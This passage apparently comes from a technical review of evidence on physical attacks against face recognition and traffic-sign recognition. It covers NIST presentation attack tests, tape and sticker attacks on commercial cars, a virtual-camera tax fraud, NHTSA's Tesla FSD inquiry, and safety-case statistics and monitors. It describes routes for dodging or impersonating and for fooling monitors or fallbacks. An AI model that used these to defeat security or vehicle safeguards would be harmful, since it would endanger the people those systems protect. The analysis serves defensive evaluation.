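PetaPixel also describes 3D-printed sunglasses, priced from $425 to $725, with black-and-white patterns inspired by the "dazzle" camouflage of early twentieth-century warships. Naval camouflage was meant to confuse people, so its history isn't evidence that similar patterns confuse a neural network. A bold pattern isn't necessarily optimised to defeat face recognition, and random face paint had only a small effect in the study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues.

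### How testers measure presentation attack detection

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test presentation attack detection. Testers present artefacts, such as printed photographs or silicone masks, along with genuine faces, and measure two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks.

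The detector's error rates are separate from the comparator's false match and false non-match rates. An impersonator has to get past the detector and match the target's record. If a detector misses 10 per cent of masks and the comparator accepts half of those, 5 per cent of attempts succeed. A product with a poor detector can therefore still be fairly secure against a bad imitation, but not against a good photograph of its owner.

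Testers should measure APCER separately for each type of attack. Suppose a detector catches all 900 printed photographs in a test but misses 60 of the 100 masks. Its overall miss rate is 6 per cent, but an attacker who chooses a mask succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

The standard defines the measurements but sets no pass mark, so whoever runs the test or buys the product has to decide how many errors are acceptable. An airport with thousands of honest travellers may set the false alarm rate first and accept the resulting miss rate. A bank may set the miss rate first and have staff deal with the false alarms.

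### What NIST found in 2023

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. The tests used about 20,000 attack presentations of nine types and 21,000 genuine ones, mostly still pictures. All 82 had a function to detect impersonation, and 27 also had one to detect evasion, NIST's term for dodging.

The table shows the lowest miss rate for each type of attack, with each algorithm's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine pictures. A dash means that NIST used the attack only in the evasion test.

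| Type of attack | Missed, impersonation test | Missed, evasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | – | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
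| Undisclosed type 9 | – | 5.2% |

No single product would achieve all of these results, because different algorithms came first for different attacks. An algorithm from the company ID R&D missed no ordinary photographs and only 0.5 per cent of those with hidden edges, but it missed 42 per cent of attacks of types 4 and 7, a weakness that testing with photographs alone would not have revealed.

Evasion was usually harder to detect than impersonation, even in the same pictures. An algorithm from CyberLink missed 13 per cent of type 4 attacks with its impersonation function and 63 per cent with its evasion function. Watchlist operators should therefore ask for the evasion figures.

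The protective masks included surgical and cloth masks, some with patterns. Two of the 27 algorithms detected every one, but the tenth-best missed 51 per cent. The test counted every mask as an attack, whatever the wearer's reason for wearing it. A detector that flags all masks would therefore get a perfect score for this type of attack, but at a gate it would stop everyone who wears a mask for their health.

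Ngan and colleagues found two fairly simple ways to reduce errors. Adding the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still picture of the same event, although NIST had only 79 impersonation videos.

The evaluation covered only software that examines a finished picture or video. It excluded infrared and depth sensors, so it provides no error rate for Face ID. It also excluded checks that ask the user to blink or turn her head, and digital attacks that replace the camera's signal. Chen and colleagues had used such an attack in 2019, with hardware that presented a computer's video output as the signal from an Android device's camera.

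NIST's published results don't show whether it tested any optimised patterns. It took all nine attack types from public sources but named only the three that several developers could detect well, so patterned eyeglass frames could be among the other six. The masks apparently had ordinary fabric patterns, since NIST describes them as commonly used protective masks. Even if NIST included the frames, its evaluation could only have shown whether detectors flagged them. To test whether the pattern also fooled a face recognition model, NIST would have had to choose one model to compute the pattern on and another to attack.

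NIST's list of face evaluation reports up to August 2025 includes no later report on presentation attack detection. The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested 21 systems, 15 of them passive, which require no action from the user. According to Biometric Update, the department set a limit of 3 per cent on false alarms. ID R&D's entry missed no attacks and stayed within the limit on two Android phones, but exceeded it on an iPhone 14, so whether the same software passes can depend on the phone. The only other passive system to catch every attack exceeded the limit on all three phones. ID R&D's results in this test can't be compared directly with its 2023 results, because the software and the attacks may have been different.

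### Tape on a speed-limit sign

Researchers have similarly tested commercially available cars by altering road signs and watching the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed speed-limit signs against a car's installed sign-recognition system.

A better-known test came a year later from the security company McAfee. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes experiments on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, whose cameras used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The researchers had developed stickers in the laboratory that misled their own models. When they put the stickers on a 35 mph sign, the Tesla camera read it as 85 mph almost immediately and very reliably.

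The researchers then found that a short strip of black tape had the same effect. The tape had no computed pattern, so it worked only through its position and shape, like the black rectangles that fooled VGG-Face. Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* reports that the car tried to accelerate to the false limit if the driver had switched on a cruise control that follows speed limits. Few laboratory studies follow an error from the wrong label to the movement of a vehicle.

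According to Fortune (2020), the car accelerated only if the driver had switched on the assistance function in a certain sequence before reaching the sign. The driver was supposed to be paying attention and could brake. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee research, thought it unlikely that anyone would use the attack before cars became fully autonomous.

### Thirty combinations and two successes

McAfee had tested one generation of camera. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied how often published attacks work across different cars. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three speed-limit signs, giving five functions to attack.

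Wang's team chose three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the camera. None of the original researchers had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with their help. The team computed each attack on two publicly available models and tested it on all five functions, giving 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

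Only two combinations worked, both against the same car, and each hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for their attacks on other models. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had a published rate of only 18.9 per cent.

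The low average understates the risk to owners of the car that failed. Two of the six attacks on its stop-sign function worked every time, and an attacker needs only one. The same car recognised every altered speed-limit sign, so the weakness was specific to the stop-sign function rather than the whole camera.

### When a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues think that memory explains part of the gap between laboratory and road results. They put an ordinary sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

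This makes it much harder to hide a sign, because a single clear view is enough for the car to remember it. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and store a sign, and let f₁ to f_m be the attack's chances of success in each. If the stretches are independent, then

success in hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

A false sign benefits from the same memory, since the car has to accept it only once:

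success in showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time because it must work in all five, while a false sign succeeds 96.9 per cent of the time because it needs to work in only one. A laboratory study that averaged over video frames would report 50 per cent for both.

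Wang and colleagues applied a version of the first formula to the three hiding attacks, using outdoor measurements of printed signs. The table compares the average success per frame with the estimated success against a car that remembers signs.

| Attack published in | Known model, per frame | Known model, with memory | Six other models, per frame | Six other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
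| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The 2018 attack hid the sign from the known model in nearly every frame at distances over 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average doesn't show this drop at close range, which is enough for a car that remembers detections from earlier frames to detect the sign.

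Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. One of the four cars had no such memory, yet it recognised the sign despite all six attacks. The car that two attacks fooled did have memory, so its camera must have missed the sign throughout the approach. Differences between the recognition models probably matter at least as much as memory.

The independence assumption also exaggerates the effect, because the same sign in the same light tends to fool a model in all neighbouring stretches or in none. If the attack in the earlier example always succeeded either in every stretch or in none, hiding the sign would work 50 per cent of the time, and so would producing a false one.

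An attack is also more likely to succeed when the car is moving faster. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but only about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of hiding the sign in any one second, then by the formula it would succeed 41 per cent of the time at 30 mph and less than 1 per cent of the time at 5 mph. Wang's team drove slowly because of the parking structure's speed limit, so their low success rate may understate the danger on an ordinary road.

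Later tests support the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks on two commercial systems. The researchers drove past the false sign ten times in each scenario, moving the car away after each drive to clear its memory. In 97 per cent of drives, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. As in Wang's study, they measured what the car displayed, which doesn't show whether it would have braked.

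### Small samples, secrecy and updates

A successful attack on a product is strong evidence that the whole system can fail, since the camera, threshold and checks were all in place. A failed attack is harder to interpret because testers usually can't see inside the product to tell whether the recognition model resisted the pattern or another part compensated for the model's error.

Three runs are also very few. At 95 per cent confidence, an attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that more runs would have changed their results, because the camera had many chances to recognise the sign in each one. They also stopped at three because three runs per sign took more than two hours for each car, and 30 would have taken at least ten hours, during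 which the light would have changed.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the market share of five brands, but they tested only four cars, and one model can't represent everything its brand sells. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they published a list of five possible models without revealing which four they had tested or which one had failed.

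NIST keeps some attack types in its evaluation secret because developers who know exactly which attacks to expect can tune their software to those and neglect others. But a buyer then can't check whether type 4, an undisclosed attack that even the best evasion detector mostly missed, is a realistic threat at her own gate. The Homeland Security evaluation withheld the suppliers' names, and ID R&D identified itself after getting a good score. Companies with bad scores have little reason to do the same, so the results linked to named companies are likely to be better than average.

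Even a detailed test result applies only to the version tested. McAfee's attack didn't work on Teslas with a newer Mobileye camera, and by 2020 the newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's technology. An update can also introduce a weakness, so a product that passed needs retesting after its maker changes the model or the threshold. Wang's team reported its findings to all four manufacturers. The maker of the car that missed the stop signs may have corrected the fault since then, but the car's owners can't ask about it because they don't know that their model failed.

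## Incident reports and official investigations

Incident reports describe failures in real use, whether criminals caused them or they happened by accident, while product tests describe failures that researchers set out to cause. None of the cases below is a confirmed crime or accident caused by an optimised occluder on a face or a road sign. The cases come from a security catalogue, the press and a government regulator, not from a full search of court records, news archives or the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, so they don't rule out such a crime or accident.

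### An exercise with an optimised patch

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes exercises as well as real attacks, so an ATLAS case is not necessarily a crime.

PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces the record of an exercise in which MITRE's own team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team wanted a targeted misclassification, a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. It accessed the service through a valid account and optimised a patch on a proxy model, a substitute for the service's own. Like the designers of the hat stickers and patterned masks, the team designed the patch to keep working as viewing conditions changed. The physical patch then caused the intended misclassifications.

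This attack is better evidence of a practical threat than a digital attack on a public model, because the target was a commercial service and the patch was a real object. But PromptRiskDB doesn't include the success rate or the name of the service, so buyers can't tell whether their supplier has the same weakness. Only two of the ten recorded steps are about preparing the attack itself. Most of the others involve research, access and resources, which a criminal would also need.

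MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* defines the technique to include patterns on stickers and T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers or light bulbs used to disrupt a sensor. PromptRiskDB lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated". It lists a technique linked to a Chinese tax fraud as "realized", and labels the fraud an "incident" rather than an "exercise". The difference suggests that MITRE had not confirmed any criminal use of a physical countermeasure when it assigned the ratings.

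### A fraud that went around the camera

According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the fraudsters bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market. They animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* suggests that they did this to get past presentation attack detection.

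Shanghai authorities prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over a scheme that deceived a face recognition service and used the tax system to send false invoices. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* explains that the attackers used a virtual camera app to feed the service a prepared video in place of a live view, and the service accepted them as the victims. AVID (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, dates the start of the scheme to 2018 and adds that the invoices came from a shell company.

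By bypassing the camera, the criminals avoided most of the difficulties of a physical attack, such as printing errors, changing light and watchful guards. The video also showed the victim's own face, so a stricter threshold would probably have helped little, as with the faces printed on T-shirts. The service needed a way to check that the pictures came from a real camera at the time of the request. NIST's 2023 tests of presentation attack detection did not cover attacks of this type, so a good score in them would not have shown whether a system could make this check.

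The reports describe the money differently. The South China Morning Post gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. Biometric Update reports that the pair allegedly netted that sum, and AVID says they collected $77 million. The first description is the most cautious, because someone who sells a fake invoice may not earn its face value.

AVID also classifies the fraud as an "adversarial example", a term that usually means an input computed to make a model err. The fraud used an animated photograph of the right person instead, so counting the entries under that heading would give a misleading estimate of how often criminals use optimised patterns.

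A newer ATLAS case uses the same route. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes how testers at iProov, a biometrics company, combined face-swap tools with virtual camera software to pass remote identity checks under a false identity. This case is also an exercise, carried out in a test environment.

### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated what happens when ordinary conditions obstruct the cameras of cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and change lanes but requires an attentive driver. Tesla has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

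NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software on 17 October 2024. It lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* places it in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Another involved a reported injury. NHTSA asked whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed in FSD.

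FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when camera visibility is too poor. This is roughly equivalent to a face recognition gate returning no answer. The gate's decision is not urgent, but a car at 60 mph travels about 54 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to react, so a late warning may be useless.

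The inquiry came to focus on those warnings. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then the case listed nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

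The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. The range of model years now runs to 2026 instead of 2024, so the increase doesn't mean that investigators found more faulty cars. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

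In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests with a deadline of 12 August. It asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asked why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

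Another request concerns updates that reduced false detections and needless braking, and what Tesla gave up to achieve this. A detector that ignores more harmless glare may also miss more of the glare that hides a lorry, a trade-off similar to the one in setting a face recognition threshold.

The letter also includes a question about whether public statements about FSD match its abilities. One such statement is Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", posted in reply to someone who had said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would have little reason to take over in fog.

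Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) covers events up to mid-October. It gives the March upgrade as the latest stage of the inquiry and lists no recall arising from the inquiry. In its letter, NHTSA calls the fault an "alleged defect".

Ordinary face coverings cause a separate problem inside the car, where a camera follows the driver's face and eyes to check that she is paying attention. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says this monitoring won't activate if the camera is covered or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides her eyes. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards under those conditions. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that he cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos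 don't show how many of those drivers, if any, had prevented monitoring by covering their eyes.

### Failure paths and frequencies

A confirmed case can prove that a particular failure happens outside the laboratory. The tax fraud showed that the service could accept pictures that were not live. An investigation can also trace the steps between the obstruction and the harm, which a benchmark that measures only lost accuracy would miss. NHTSA, for example, found that warnings came too late.

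Neither case gives a frequency. Nine crashes could be many or few, depending on how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for separate figures for fog and clear weather. To judge whether FSD makes driving in fog more dangerous, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of people driving similar cars themselves in the same conditions.

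The crash count also depends on definitions. NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. Without that margin, the count would miss crashes in which the software handed control to the driver one second before impact. The count excludes near misses. Digital Trends mentions a driver who said he swerved at the last moment after FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog.

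Early reports can also be wrong about the cause. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact or that anything had impaired the cameras' view.

### Why many failures leave no record

Dodging is especially hard to count. Suppose 20 wanted people walk past a watchlist camera among 100,000 others, and the system recognises 12 of them. The operator sees 12 alerts, but in the log the eight people it missed look the same as the 100,000 who were never on the list. The operator would learn of a miss only from another source, such as a later arrest, and would then have to find the old footage and work out whether patterned glasses, a scarf or bad light caused it.

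Impersonation is more likely to be discovered because it often has a victim, such as someone who loses money or an employee who finds her name in the entry log for a day she was on holiday. Even then, the victim may blame a stolen password. An altered road sign can leave physical evidence, but nobody may report it if the driver brakes in time. After a crash, investigators might mistake a few stickers for vandalism unless they already suspected an attack.

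A company that discovers a failure may have reasons to keep quiet, since publicity can damage sales, invite lawsuits and show other attackers what works. The company may also be unable to identify all the relevant cases. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Information that reaches a regulator may still not reach the public, because NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for business information and submit a redacted version for publication. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and reports that Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises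 the same problem of redacted federal records. Carmakers have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the owner of an office whose face-recognition lock let in a stranger may have no similar duty.

These gaps make an empty record weak evidence that no attacks took place. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone notices one attack in five, investigators identify the pattern in 30 per cent of those, and the organisation publishes 30 per cent of what they find. Each attack then has a 1.8 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3) of entering the public record, and the chance that none of 20 independent attacks appears there is about 70 per cent (0.982²⁰). If half of all attacks entered the record, that chance would be about one in a million. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, damaging impersonation, which is more likely to come to light, than against dodging.

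## How the evidence enters a safety case

A clean incident record can't show that a system is safe, so its owner has to base the safety case on tests and measurements. Suppose a factory has 500 employees and an unattended door to its chemical store. To enter, an employee taps her badge and looks into a camera, and the system compares her face with the photograph on file for that badge. The door handles 1,000 entries a day, 250 days a year.

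### An argument for an unattended gate

The owner's claim has to be more specific than "the door is secure" so that she can test it. She claims that an intruder who has a stolen badge and tries to pass as its holder will succeed at most 5 per cent of the time. She expects about two such intruders a year, so she is accepting roughly one break-in every ten years.

She then states the operating conditions: one person at a time, half a metre to a metre from the camera, in normal indoor light. People may wear ordinary glasses and headscarves, but not masks or sunglasses. Employees can follow these rules, but an intruder has no reason to, so the argument must also cover what the door does when someone breaks them. This door stays locked and connects the person to a guard by intercom.

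The hazard is an unauthorised person among the chemicals, and a false match is only one way for that to happen. An intruder might also feed the system a prepared video instead of the camera's signal, as the Chinese tax fraudsters did, or walk in behind an employee. Dodging doesn't let anyone in, but false rejections can also be dangerous if they keep an employee from reaching a leaking valve, so a stricter threshold isn't automatically safer.

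The requirements come next. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* that a performance requirement should always name the conditions in which it must hold. In their example, a car's detector must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead under every condition on a stated list. The owner of the door could similarly require that it wrongly reject no more than 2 per cent of genuine attempts under her operating conditions, with separate limits for people wearing glasses and people wearing headscarves.

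For intruders, the requirement must specify types of attack instead, such as printed photographs, silicone masks and patterned frames. The badge locks after three failed attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the intruder gets in with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. To keep that below 5 per cent, p must be no more than 1.7 per cent for each type of attack.

The owner can now look for evidence that the door meets these requirements.

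| Evidence | Use in the argument for the door | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A reason to include small patterned objects in the tests | Treating a formula for classifiers as a success rate at the door |
| Benchmarks | An estimate of how often the door will reject employees in ordinary glasses or headscarves | Treating a low false match rate as resistance to attack |
| Laboratory attacks | A list of objects to try on this door | Applying a published success rate to a different model |
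| Defence experiments | A reason to prefer one product, if the attack was adaptive | Assuming that a defence against one object works against others |
| Product tests | The closest evidence about the whole door | Averaging over types of attack, or applying the result to a later version |
| Incident reports | Routes that a laboratory might overlook | Assuming that no reports means no break-ins |

The false match rate is especially easy to misuse because it looks like the number the owner needs. It measures how often a system accepts zero-effort impostors, and the 2016 eyeglass frames got past a threshold that had stopped all of them. Results from presentation attack tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3 are more relevant.

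Some doubt will remain, because the owner can't test a pattern that nobody has invented, and every update requires a retest. She should record these gaps in the safety case and state what else would reopen it, such as a published attack on the same product.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers attack the door 300 times and never get in. By the 3/n rule, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the attack's true success rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, all 300 attempts would fail only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). One success in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

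The owner needs to show only that the rate is at most 1.7 per cent, which takes 176 attacks without a success. If the badge allowed ten attempts instead of three, the rate per attempt would have to be at most 0.5 per cent, and she would need 585 attacks without a success. A tighter limit on attempts therefore makes the door safer and also reduces the number of attacks she has to test. With six types of attack, she would need about 280 of each, again without a success, to be 95 per cent confident about all six at once.

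These numbers assume independent trials, which are hard to arrange. Ten testers might each make 30 attempts in the same pair of frames. If success depended entirely on who wore them, the owner would have ten results, not 300, and the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent. A standard correction deals with cases in between:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the 300 trials give about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the limit is 6.6 per cent.

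Even 300 independent trials put an upper limit on the success rate only for attacks like those the testers sampled. Trials with printed photographs, for example, provide no evidence about patterned eyeglass frames. An intruder who buys the same product can also practice on it beforehand and use whichever attack works best.

The risk depends on how many attempts an intruder gets, as well as on each attempt's chance of success. In the weaker impersonations of 2016, the model ranked the target first in about 16 per cent of pictures, though never with a score above the threshold. If an intruder had a 16 per cent chance per attempt at the door, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.84³).

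A better model that halved the success rate per attempt to 8 per cent would reduce the intruder's overall chance of success to 22 per cent. Allowing only one attempt would reduce it to 16 per cent without changing the model. A guard watching on a screen who noticed half of all attempts in time to stop them and end the attack would reduce it to about 13 per cent, also without changing the model.

The limit on attempts also has to carry over from one day to the next. If the counter resets every night, an intruder with a 1 per cent chance per attempt can make 90 attempts in a month and has a 60 per cent chance of getting in.

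### From a wrong label to a missed stop

One wrong decision by a face recognition system is enough to open a door. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so misreading one seldom matters. An error becomes dangerous when it lasts so long that the car can no longer stop in time.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculated that point for a car approaching a stop sign. With speed s in kilometres per hour, reaction time r in seconds and tyre grip f,

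stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a one-second reaction and a grip of 0.75 on dry asphalt, the car needs about 25.8 metres to stop. On a wet road with a grip of 0.25, it needs 50.7 metres.

If the camera could normally read the sign from distance D, the longest harmless error lasts

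t = (D − stopping distance) / speed

with the speed in metres per second. For a sign readable from 60 metres, the car has about 2.5 seconds to spare on the dry road but only 0.7 seconds on the wet one.

Vassilev and colleagues describe the dry-road figure as a comfortable stop, but it requires braking at about 7 metres per second squared, which most passengers would consider an emergency. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 43 metres to stop.

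One study ran five object-recognition models in a driving simulator and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance used for a dry road, and not fall below 0.75 afterwards. Some tests used a sign whose contrast, texture and colour had been altered to mislead the models. Others used an unaltered sign with something in front of it.

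| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, glare | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Unaltered sign partly behind a parked ambulance, clear weather | about 0 | about 13 m |
| Unaltered sign partly behind a tree, heavy rain and fog | 0.70 | about 8 m |

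All five scenes fail, and the late recovery helps little. The car travels 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction time before it starts to brake, so it reaches the sign at close to full speed even if the models recognise it from 13 metres away.

Glare made no difference to the altered sign at the stopping distance, while fog almost eliminated the models' confidence. However, Vassilev and colleagues report no result for an unaltered sign in the same fog, so fog alone may explain most of the drop. The glare setting is also odd because it placed the sun ten degrees below the horizon, which they treat as night elsewhere in the study.

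At the critical distance, the parked ambulance impaired perception more than the altered sign did in clear weather. A car maker that tested only deliberate alterations would miss a common and more serious problem.

The averages don't directly show how a real car would behave. An average of 0.40 could mean that two models detected the sign with full confidence and three didn't detect it at all, so a car using one of the better models might have stopped. The 0.75 requirement is also strict, because the average can't reach it if two of the five models miss the sign. The simulator's images aren't photorealistic, and its weather is simplified.

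Two drives in a real car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign, had similar problems. At 10 mph, confidence was high from 28 metres, fell to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, confidence was about zero at the stopping distance and didn't pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. A car that remembers signs, like three of those Wang and colleagues tested, could have ignored the drop at 10 mph, but memory wouldn't have helped at 25 mph because the models hadn't recognised the sign in time.

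A missed stop sign leads to a crash only if another road user is in the way and neither the driver nor another part of the car detects the danger. A safety case should estimate the likelihood of each of these conditions separately.

### Monitors, fallbacks and contracts

If a model sometimes makes mistakes, another component can try to catch them during operation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety monitors as components that detect a dangerous situation and trigger a corrective action. For example, a factory robot can measure the distance to the nearest obstacle with a laser, compare it with its braking distance, and stop if the obstacle is too close. That monitor is simple and doesn't depend on a neural network.

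Perception is harder to monitor. A laser can detect that something is ahead but can't tell a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for every object would be useless. The model's confidence is a poor guide because neural networks can be highly confident and wrong. Many monitors flag images unlike the training data, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that a model can handle unfamiliar images correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. They also expect deliberate attacks to fool general-purpose monitors.

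Disagreement between models can fail as a warning sign. On the 25 mph drive, none of the five models detected the stop sign at the stopping distance, so a monitor that checked for disagreement would not have raised an alarm.

At the factory door, false alarms are the main difficulty. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of intruders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine entries would raise 2,500 false alarms a year and catch, on average, 1.6 of the two intruders. About one alarm in 1,560 would be real. A guard who answers ten false alarms a day may soon open the door without looking closely.

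An intruder can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If the guard lets in one in ten impostors who claim the camera isn't working, the owner misses her 5 per cent target even with a perfect face check. So she needs to test the guard's procedure as well as the camera.

The door can stay locked when its monitor raises an alarm, but a car that stopped in a motorway lane would create a new danger. Relying on the driver to take over is also risky, as NHTSA's findings on Tesla's late warnings show.

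A perception contract takes a different approach by building the possible errors into the control system. In Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, it consists of a set M(x) of possible readings for each true state x of the car, such as its distance from the vehicle ahead. It must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every covered state and environment, the model's actual reading lies inside M(x).
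- Correctness: if the controller acts on any reading inside M(x), the car stays within a set of safe states.

If both hold, the car stays safe even if the model is never exactly right. The car doesn't know its true state while driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse to estimate all the states that could have produced a reading. The car then acts on the riskiest of them. If the camera reading gives a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be from 22 to 34, the car behaves as though it were 22.

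They tested this in simulation on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. Without correction, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45 of them, all in fog or rain. The method prevented 33 of those failures and lengthened the successful journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average.

In the other 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set, so conformance didn't hold. Miao and colleagues had learned the set from about 5,000 examples, and it contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of new cases. The proof of safety is therefore only as reliable as the data used to learn the set. Those data covered weather but not attackers, who would look for readings that put the true state outside the set.

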